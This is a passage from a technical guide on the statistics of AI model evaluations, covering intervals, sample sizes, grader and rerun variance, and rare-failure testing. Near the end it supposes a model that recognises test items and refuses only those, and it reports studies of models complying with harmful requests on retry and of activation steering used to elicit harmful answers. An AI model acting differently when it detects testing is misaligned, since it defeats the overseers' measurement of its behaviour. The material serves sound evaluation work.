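| Normal | 90.6% to 101.4% | 94.3% to 97.7% |
| Wilson | 86.5% to 98.9% | 93.9% to 97.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 86.3% to 99.5% | 93.9% to 97.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 86.5% to 98.8% | 93.9% to 97.4% |
| Hoeffding | 76.8% to 100% | 89.9% to 100% |

The normal interval, which Anthropic recommends, includes impossible scores above 100% on 50 items, and its lower end is four points higher than Wilson's.

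The Clopper–Pearson interval, the two-sided version of the exact bound, contains the true score at least 95% of the time for any true score and any number of items. This guarantee makes the interval somewhat wider.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each true score was before the run. With a uniform prior, every score from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After k correct answers out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is its middle 95%. No other formula in the table gives the probability that the model misses the threshold, which is q in the cost-based rule.

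Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of √( ln(2/α) / 2n ), where α is the permitted error. The guarantee holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1, including partial credit, and at any sample size. But the formula doesn't use the observed score, so the interval is very wide. A half-width of 5 points takes 738 items, three times the 246 in the earlier example.

Bowyer and colleagues make the most detailed case against the normal interval. In their main simulation, they drew 100 true scores at random between 0 and 100%. For each score, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and they repeated the whole process five times. The normal interval's coverage was too low at every size, including 100 items, where it was 92.5%. Coverage was also too low for the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results thousands of times. The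 Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even on small sets.

The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all true scores, so it understates the errors near the ends of the scale, where they are concentrated. The errors also make release decisions too lenient. For example, with 100 items, a threshold of 95% and a one-sided normal bound, a model passes if it answers at least 98 items correctly. A model whose true score is exactly 95% does so 11.8% of the time, more than twice the permitted 5%. Under the Wilson and exact bounds, it needs at least 99 correct answers, which happens 3.7% of the time.

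Bowyer and colleagues agree that normal intervals are fine when their assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse on large test sets. They decline to name a number of items above which the normal interval becomes safe, because that number depends on the context. Bayesian results depend on the prior, but when they tested cases in which models did much better or worse than a uniform prior suggests, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones.

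*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent check of Bowyer and colleagues' findings, and it supports them on single scores. Arawjo simulated evaluations with up to 100 items at 12 true scores from 2% to 98%. The normal interval contained the true score 69.1% of the time at 15 items and 91.3% at 100, while the Wilson interval contained it 95.6% and 94.6% of the time. The normal interval did worse here than in Bowyer and colleagues' results, probably because seven of the 12 true scores were within 10 points of 0% or 100%. On small samples from real benchmarks, with the full benchmark's score taken as the truth, the normal interval's overall coverage was 90.6% and the Wilson interval's was 95.8%. Arawjo disputes the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose for comparing two models.

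The remaining disagreement is about which of the better formulas to use. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. In Arawjo's simulations it was about a tenth wider than Wilson on average, but its coverage was at least 95.0% for every combination of score and size, while Wilson's fell to 90.8% in the worst one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls the downside of Clopper–Pearson modest and leaves the choice to the user, but prefers the Agresti–Coull interval, which is related to Wilson's and slightly more cautious.

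One sensible approach is to report scores with Wilson intervals and write the release rule with exact bounds. Readers of a score want an interval that contains the true value about 95% of the time on average. A release rule has to meet its stated error rate for a model right at the threshold, which good average coverage doesn't guarantee. The two methods often give the same passing score, as they did in the examples with 100, 200 and 283 items.

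### Subgroups need their own numbers

A test with just enough items to reach a given half-width for its overall score won't reach it for each subgroup. If 283 items cover four languages equally, each language has about 71. At a score of 90%, the half-width is 3.5 points overall but 7 points for each language. Under the strict rule, a model at 90% in every language would have only a 27% chance of passing in any given one.

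An overall score can hide a serious weakness. A model that scores 95% in three languages and 75% in a fourth averages 90%, which is above a threshold of 85%. For this reason, McKinney and colleagues recommend specifying analyses by age group, sex, race and ethnicity in advance.

Published benchmarks rarely have enough items to measure scores by category precisely. According to Bowyer and colleagues, FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, has about 300 of them in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three. With the average of 13 problems per category, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 50% extends about 27 points either way, so a chart of scores by category would mostly show noise.

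A developer who wants to hold every subgroup to the threshold must set the number of test items for each one separately. Testing four languages with 283 items each takes 1,132 items, but a model at 90% would then pass all four only 41% of the time if the results are independent. Raising that chance to 80% takes 457 items per language, or 1,828 in all.

Drawing the same number of items from each language distorts the overall score unless the developer weights the results by usage. Suppose 80% of customers write in English, 10% in French and 5% in each of two other languages. If the model scores about the same in each, the weighted score from those 1,828 items is only as precise as a score from 698 items drawn in proportion to usage. Equal samples are usually worth the loss of precision, because drawing in proportion would leave each of the two smallest languages with about 91 items.

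When a developer can't collect enough test items for every subgroup, it can limit what it concludes from the small ones. *Qistas* (2026), a preregistered protocol for testing the fairness of language models, uses pairs of test items and runs formal statistical tests only on whole test categories. For a single subject area with 30 to 40 pairs, it reports an interval but no test. Below 25 pairs, the analysis program automatically prints "insufficient sample" beside the interval, so nobody can drop the warning when writing up the results.

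*Qistas* used the same calculation before collecting any data and raised its number of pairs from 30 to 50, because 30 would reveal only very large differences in how often a model refuses requests. Even with 50 pairs, the test can detect a three-to-one imbalance in refusals only if the model treats the two halves of a pair differently in about 60% of pairs.

### A precision specification

A team can put all of this on one page before the run. The example below is for an imaginary customer-service assistant that works in four languages.

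| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Score | Share of customer questions answered correctly; unreadable answers count as wrong |
| Items | 500 questions per language, drawn at random from last quarter's conversations, at most one per conversation; one trial each |
| Threshold | 85% in every language |
| Score that ought to pass | 90% in every language, with at least an 80% chance of passing all four |
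| Permitted error | At most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true score is 85% or less in any language |
| Pass | 439 or more correct in every language |
| Fail | 406 or fewer correct in any language |
| Inconclusive | Any other result; the only release allowed is a trial in which staff check every answer |
| Reporting | Score and 95% Wilson interval for each language; total weighted by usage; topics within a language get an interval and no verdict |

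The methods above give 457 items, rounded up here to 500. The pass mark comes from an exact one-sided 95% bound. The fail mark uses a permitted error of 1.25% per language, which is 5% divided among the four languages. If the assistant's true score is 90% in every language, it passes in any one language about 95% of the time and in all four about 83% of the time.

Before signing, the team should also check how often the tests would reject an assistant that it would mind rejecting more than it first assumed. An assistant with a true score of 88% in every language is above the threshold, yet it would pass all four tests only about 12% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,370 questions per language, or nearly 5,500 in total.

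## Which sources of random variation must the interval include?

The calculations so far assumed that items are independent, that the model attempts each one once, and that the marking has no errors. Few AI evaluations meet all three assumptions, because evaluators often run several trials per item, write several questions about the same document, or have paid raters or another AI model do the marking. Each of these practices changes the interval, and most make it wider than the simple formula gives.

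A second team repeating the evaluation from scratch would draw new items and random seeds, and might hire other raters. If the release decision should still hold under those changes, the interval must include the variation they cause.

### These items, or items like them

An interval for benchmark accuracy covers only the model's inconsistency on the items in the set, while one for generalized accuracy also covers the choice of items. Miller gives a formula that separates these two parts. Let xᵢ be the model's chance of passing item i, n the number of items and K the number of trials per item. Then

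Var(score) = ( Var(x) + E[σ²] / K ) / n

Var(x) is the between-item variance, which is large when some items are much harder than others. E[σ²] is the within-item variance, the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). It is large when the model often passes an item on one trial and fails it on the next. For benchmark accuracy, the Var(x) term drops out.

In Miller's worked example, the items' chances of passing are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. With 200 items, the 95% half-widths are as follows.

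| Trials per item | Half-width for benchmark accuracy | Half-width for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 2 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 4 | 2.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 4.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.0 points |

Benchmark accuracy is enough when the benchmark contains every task the model will do, as when a buyer needs a model to fill in 40 particular forms. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all public. Almost every other release decision requires the right-hand column.

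Some published intervals cover only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reanalysed results for 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The leaderboard's intervals, which cover only rerun variation, do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of adjacently ranked models. When Messing added the variation from the choice of tasks and from the software that connects a model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

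Treating every trial as a separate item causes a similar error. Ten trials on each of 200 items make 2,000 results, for which the simple formula gives a half-width of 2.2 points. The correct half-width in Miller's example is 4.4 points.

### When more trials stop helping

Extra trials reduce only the within-item part, so they soon bring little benefit. In the example above, running 400 items once gives the same half-width as running 200 items four times and takes half as many trials. Running 800 items once gives a half-width of 3.5 points, which is narrower than any number of trials on 200 items can give.

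Extra trials can still be the better purchase if new items are expensive. For a fixed budget, the best number of trials per item is

K = √( (cost of a new item / cost of a trial) × E[σ²] / Var(x) )

In Miller's example, this gives 10 trials per item if an expert charges $100 to write an item and a trial costs $2. If a new item costs no more than a trial, this gives 1.4 trials per item, so one or two are enough.

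The ratio of the two variances differs between tests, even at the same average score. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its statistical study, models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguin data and one about logical fallacies. The models answered each question more consistently on the penguin task than on the fallacies task, but their performance varied more across questions. An evaluator would therefore gain more from extra questions on the penguin task and from extra trials on the fallacies task.

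Inconsistency also tends to be concentrated in a few items. When *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a much larger set of reruns. It covers three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each combination was run on the full set ten times, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

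One agent averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. For a single run on 500 independent tasks, the simple formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, which already includes variation from both task sampling and reruns. Rerun variation accounts for less than a quarter of the total variance. The 95% interval has a half-width of 4.1 points with one run, and unlimited runs on the same tasks would reduce it only to about 3.6.

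*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. These run counts match a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on the same 500 tasks. That many runs would not be enough to show that the gain also holds on new tasks.

Evaluators should estimate the within-item part of the variation item by item. Running the whole evaluation five times and taking the spread of the five scores gives a very poor estimate. In a simulation by Wang with 100 items and five trials each, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times that of the item-by-item one.

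Lowering the temperature to make a model more consistent is counterproductive. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are again spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it either always passes or always fails a given item. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra trials can no longer reduce the total variance.

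Wang found the same trade-off on the coding benchmark CRUXEval. In comparisons between models, within-item variation made up most of the total variation at a temperature of 0.8, and between-item variation made up most of it at 0.2. The total was similar at both temperatures. A lower temperature can also change the score, so evaluators should test at the temperature that users will get. The agent that averaged 31.4% in the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 20.4% at a temperature of zero, and its runs still differed from each other.

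### Items that come in groups

Items about the same passage, customer or piece of software tend to be right or wrong together, which lowers the effective sample size. If the groups are of equal size, the loss depends on the number of items per group, m, and on the correlation between results in the same group, ρ. The variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

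effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 500 questions in groups of five with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the effective sample size is about 167. This reduction can change a decision. A score of 84% on 500 independent questions gave an interval from 80.5% to 87.0%, entirely above a threshold of 80%. With an effective sample size of 167, the interval runs from 77.7% to 88.8%, so the result is inconclusive.

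Writing more questions about the same passages adds little precision. With 100 passages and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 200, however many questions each passage has. The Rwandan triage test set described earlier had 17,942 rows made from nine sentences. At the same correlation, its effective sample size would be below 18.

When Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, the effect of grouping varied widely. The last column of the table below follows from the ratios.

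| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Correct standard error ÷ simple one | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (several questions per passage) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (several questions per passage) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (the same question in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives only about a third as much information. After the run, the evaluator can calculate the correct standard error without assuming a value for ρ:

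SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error rises.

To plan the sample size, a team must guess ρ from a pilot or from an earlier model's results on similar items, then multiply the number of independent items by the design effect. The earlier example that needed 283 independent items would need about 850 in groups of five with ρ = 0.5. Drawing one question per conversation, as the imaginary customer-service team did, avoids this increase.

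### Mixed models

Some evaluations have several kinds of grouping at once, for example when every model answers every item and several raters mark each answer. A mixed model can estimate all the sources of variation together. In its simplest form for pass-or-fail items, it is

log( P / (1 − P) ) = aⱼ + bᵢ

where P is the probability that AI model j passes item i, aⱼ is the AI model's ability and bᵢ is how easy the item is. The analyst treats the bᵢ as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its width from the data. Further terms can represent passages, raters or days. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how defence testers use such a term for day-to-day changes in performance, so that their results apply beyond the few days of the test.

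NIST tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar scores but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula gave intervals much wider than necessary. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid, but averaging several trials per item gave narrower ones, and the mixed model narrowed them further.

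The mixed model gains this extra precision by assuming more. The items must be random draws from the population of interest, their difficulties must roughly follow the assumed curve, and the equation must include every important grouping. The simple equation also assumes that each item is equally hard for every AI model, after allowing for ability. If these assumptions are wrong, the interval can be too narrow.

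Analysts can use the fitted model to check some of this. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the tested models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models. Such findings can help repair an evaluation set. For a release rule, the clustered standard error is usually the safer default because it makes fewer assumptions that could fail. A mixed model is worth the extra risk mainly when groupings overlap.

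### Repeated safety tests

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply when someone asks again. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. An AI grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label varied across the 20 answers for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

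This has little effect on the average refusal rate in a single-trial test. One of the models refused 79.3% of the time, and a single trial on each of 876 independent requests would measure that rate with a half-width of about 2.7 points. The simple formula already includes the randomness of single trials.

A single trial is much less reliable for judging one particular request. For the model that Larsen studied most closely, one answer matched the majority of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. When the temperature was held fixed, one answer matched the majority of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. These figures somewhat overstate reliability because the single answer is itself counted in finding the majority. All four models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently.

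Instability matters most when attackers can try again. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer worried about persistent attackers should therefore score the model by the share of requests it refuses in all ten trials, and calculate the interval from that score, with one result per request.

### Infrastructure in agent tests

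An agent that writes and runs programs can fail a task because its computer runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended limits to no limits at all. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than under strict enforcement, and the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

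Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes, and the score changed by no more than chance could explain. Beyond that, the extra capacity made the test easier, because the agent could solve tasks it could not solve before, for instance by installing large software packages. In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten trials each, providing up to five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

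Resource limits are a fixed setting, so testing more items under the same limits does not average out their effect. The evaluator should use the limits that users will have and report them. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

Other infrastructure effects vary at random. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of network traffic, but it did not measure the effect. If an evaluator runs every trial in one afternoon, they all share that afternoon's conditions, so the interval will not include this variation. Spreading the trials over several days makes the variation visible and averages some of it out.

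### Human raters

People often disagree about whether an answer is toxic, helpful or safe. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, used real ratings to simulate evaluations with different numbers of items and raters, and checked which combinations reliably detected that one model was worse than another. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often required more than ten.

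The best way to spend a rating budget depends on what the score measures. Korn and Welty found that if it measures agreement with the majority opinion, adding items generally helps more than adding raters. If it should reflect the whole range of opinion, more raters per item are essential. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

That total is probably too low for many projects, because the simulation treated every rating as independent. One rater usually marks many items, and a strict rater lowers the score on all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) reran the analysis on social media comments that raters had received in batches of 20. When the simulation kept the batches together, the number of ratings needed to detect the worse model rose from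 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for some other measures. The worse model in this test had 30% of its responses altered at random, so detecting a smaller difference would take more ratings.

When the same raters mark every answer, the number of raters limits how precise the result can be. Suppose four people each mark every answer, and their pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. The choice of raters alone then gives a standard error of 5/√4, or 2.5 points. The 95% interval therefore has a half-width of at least 4.9 points, and only adding raters, not items, can reduce that minimum.

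### AI graders

AI graders are often consistent, but consistency does not make them accurate. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a grader gave each of 20 responses the same score in two separate runs. That yields a perfect reliability coefficient of 1.000, which an inaccurate grader could also get.

A grader can give different labels to identical answers. Larsen found 154 requests for which one model produced five answers that matched letter for letter, and the grader gave mixed labels on nine of those requests. A second grader, from another company, disagreed with the first on about 11% of answers.

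The choice of grader can add more variance to a benchmark score than the choice of items. Messing analysed 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by MLCommons, which funded the research. Average differences between three AI graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. On a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key and no grader, about 80% of the variance came from the items. The AILuminate percentages are rough because there were only three graders, but grader-related terms still accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance when any one grader was left out.

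Adding items while using only one grader narrows the interval around that grader's result. Messing simulated this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With 2,000 comparisons, simple 95% intervals from one grader and one wording of its instructions contained the average across all graders and wordings only 78% of the time, less often than with 100 comparisons. On AILuminate, using three graders and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

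Averaging graders does not remove errors that they share, so the evaluator also needs human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe how to use them. Let q₁ be the chance that the grader passes a correct answer, q₀ the chance that it fails an incorrect one, and θ the model's true score. The expected share of passes, p, is

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

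Solving this for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A grader that passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones would pass 86.5% of the answers from a model whose true score is 90%. The direction of the error depends on the model's true score. In an example by Lee and colleagues, a grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones overrates models whose true score is below 75% and underrates those above it.

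The correction has its own random error, because the evaluator must estimate q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have also marked. With m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers in that set and n test items, the variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The number of test items appears only in the first term, so testing more items shrinks that term toward zero but doesn't change the other two. The table applies the formula to a model with a true score of 90% and the 95%/90% grader, with calibration labels split equally between correct and incorrect answers.

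| Test items | Half-width, error-free grader | Half-width, 200 calibration labels | Half-width, 1,000 calibration labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.6 points | 5.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 5,000 | 0.8 points | 4.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 50,000 | 0.3 points | 4.6 points | 2.1 points |

The imaginary customer-service team planned 500 questions per language and expected an assistant at 90% to pass in any one language about 95% of the time. If it used this grader with 200 labels, the chance would fall to about half.

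The split between correct and incorrect answers in the calibration set also matters. With 173 correct answers and 27 incorrect ones, the limit for 200 labels falls from 4.6 points to 3.7, because most of this model's answers are correct and the grader's errors on those contribute most to the variance. The method assumes that the human labels are right and that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the test items as on the calibration set. Those rates could differ for a new model with an unfamiliar writing style, so a team should label some of that model's own answers.

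### Errors that no sample size removes

Random variation averages out with enough repeated sampling, but bias shifts every result in the same direction. Suppose a model helps with 10% of harmful requests in ordinary use, but recognises half of the test items as tests and refuses all of those. Its measured rate will be about 5%. With 10,000 items, the 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 5.4%, which excludes the true rate of 10%.

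Weak elicitation, a failure to bring out what the model can do, has the same effect. One of Messing's prompts for the multiple-choice test left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers ran on until the system cut them off. Marking those answers wrong would have attributed a fault in the prompt to the model.

Bias can also raise scores. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reran a set of public software problems after blocking most internet access and hiding project history that could reveal the answers. Scores changed by less than 1 point for one Claude model and by 9.1 points for a later one. This is a vendor's own test, but it shows that the same leak can affect two models very differently, so a correction measured on an old model may be wrong for a new one.

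Evaluators need separate experiments to find biases like these. They can give the same items to a second team with better prompts, or disguise some items as ordinary user requests. If a bias might remain, the release rule should add its plausible size to the statistical bound. For example, a model whose score on a dangerous-skill test has an upper bound of 12% meets a 15% limit. But if better prompts could plausibly raise the score by 5 points, the bound becomes 17% and the model fails.

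## How many tests does it take to show that a failure is rare?

Some failures, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, are so serious that a developer will accept them only if they are very rare. An evaluation with a few hundred items will often show no such failures, but the failure rate may still be above zero. A model that fails on 1% of requests has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tests without failing.

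### Tests without a failure

Let p be the failure rate that the developer wants to rule out, and let each test be one trial on a newly drawn item. A model that fails at rate p gets through n independent tests without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the chance of wrongly passing such a model at or below the permitted error α, the developer needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

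n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. At 99% confidence, the numbers are 459 and 4,603. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% therefore requires about 50% more tests, while lowering the limit by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many.

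The "rule of three" is a shortcut for 95% confidence. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, after n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 500 clean tests show that the rate is below about 0.6%.

The formula assumes independent tests drawn at random from users' requests and a grader that makes no errors. If the grader misses one failure in five, 2,995 clean results show only that the rate is below 0.125%. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, the tests will usually produce about three false alarms even for a perfect model, so people need to check every flagged answer.

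### Allowing for some failures

A zero-failure requirement blocks many models that are good enough. If the limit is a 1% failure rate, a model that fails on only 0.25% of requests has less than a 50% chance of passing all 299 tests. Allowing a few failures improves the model's chance of passing but requires more tests.

| Permitted failures | Tests needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a model with a 0.25% rate passes |
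|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 47% |
| 1 | 473 | 67% |
| 2 | 628 | 79% |
| 3 | 773 | 87% |

The evaluator must choose a row before the run. Suppose a team plans 299 tests with no failures permitted, but extends the run to 473 tests with one failure permitted if it sees one failure. A model with a true failure rate of 1% then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it can pass at either 299 tests or 473.

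### From a rate to a number of failures

A low failure rate can mean many failures if enough people use the model. At a million requests a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. A rate of one in a million means one failure a day on average, and a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* makes the same point about a one-in-a-billion failure when a billion people run agents continuously.

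A developer can therefore set a limit on the failure rate by dividing the number of failures it would tolerate by the number of requests it expects. At this volume, tolerating one failure a day means a limit of one in a million, and testing that limit directly takes about three million trials without a failure. If the developer would tolerate only one failure a year, the test takes about 1.1 billion.

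Three million short text answers at one cent each would cost $30,000, which a large developer can easily afford. Three million long agent tasks at $10 each, a plausible price, would cost $30 million. Collecting three million realistic, independent requests may be harder than paying for the answers. A limited release supplies real requests, but if it receives 1% of one million daily requests, it needs 300 days to collect three million.

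### The RAND calculation for self-driving cars

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the time, human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the required distances at 95% confidence.

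| What the test must do | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe before release by test-driving alone. They recommended other methods, such as simulation, alongside pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as they learn more.

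The formula behind the second row of the table also applies to AI models. To estimate a rare failure rate to within a relative error δ, a tester needs enough trials to expect (1.96/δ)² failures. For an error of 20%, that is 96 failures, however rare they are. Measuring a rate of one in 10,000 that precisely takes about 960,000 trials.

Deployed fleets have since driven distances that were not feasible in 2016. Waymo's taxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company's safety data to March cover 220.6 million miles and show about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 50 expected from human drivers over that distance. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

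These results needed far fewer miles than the bottom row of the table suggests because the improvement was much larger than 20%. By the same kind of calculation, a 578-million-mile test that permitted two deaths would have an 87% chance of showing that a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers was safer.

Waymo does not yet compare fatal crashes separately, because they are so rare that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its total is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to driving without a death. The news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell into the road and died after being struck by another car. A plan that allowed one death would have required 435 million miles.

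Waymo's city figures also show that zero failures is weak evidence when few were expected. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, meaning none at all, in both Atlanta and Los Angeles. In Atlanta, its cars had driven 5.4 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes. Drivers no safer than average would have no serious crashes over that distance 29% of the time. In Los Angeles, its cars had driven 51.8 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 7.8, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

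Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers, after the decision to deploy. The evidence also combines many versions of the software, because analysing each one separately would reduce statistical power. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months has the same problem, because failure-free use of the old model does not directly test the new one.

### Testing risky requests more often

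A developer can reduce the number of trials by concentrating them where failures are likely. In stratified sampling, the developer divides requests into categories, tests each one separately and weights the results by each category's share of use. Suppose 1% of requests ask about drug doses, and the developer wants to show that dangerous errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 requests overall. If these errors occur only in dosing answers, the developer needs to show only that fewer than 1% of those answers are dangerous, which takes 299 tests with no dangerous errors. Random sampling of all requests would take about 30,000.

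Stratified sampling reduces the number of trials needed only if we can assume that the other requests are safe. Showing through tests alone that they fail less than once in 10,000 times would take another 30,000 trials. Stratified sampling therefore works best when something outside the evaluation rules out those failures, such as an agent having no permission to delete files in most tasks.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to answers to a given prompt. They alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then draw k answers from the altered version. The estimated harm rate of the original model is

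(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 if not, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered one does. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely from the altered model counts as one hundredth of a failure.

To show why rare answers matter, the researchers first gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

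Importance sampling matched the results of this brute-force approach with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate harm rates near one in 10,000. But at that rate, 10,000 brute-force samples contain only one failure on average, so they are a weak check on the method. The main comparison also left out prompts for which brute force found no harmful answers. The method's accuracy at rates well below one in 10,000 is therefore largely untested.

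The method requires access to the model's weights, a reliable grader, and an altered model that produces every important kind of failure the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls a breach of the last condition "under-coverage". If the altered model almost never produces some kind of failure, most runs will miss it and give an estimate that is too low. A run that happens to include it will give that one answer an enormous weight.

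Another approach searches for prompts that trigger a failure, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest failures it often finds no such prompts and returns an estimate of zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. They do not need to build an unsafe model, but the amount of work they save depends on recognising such answers early.

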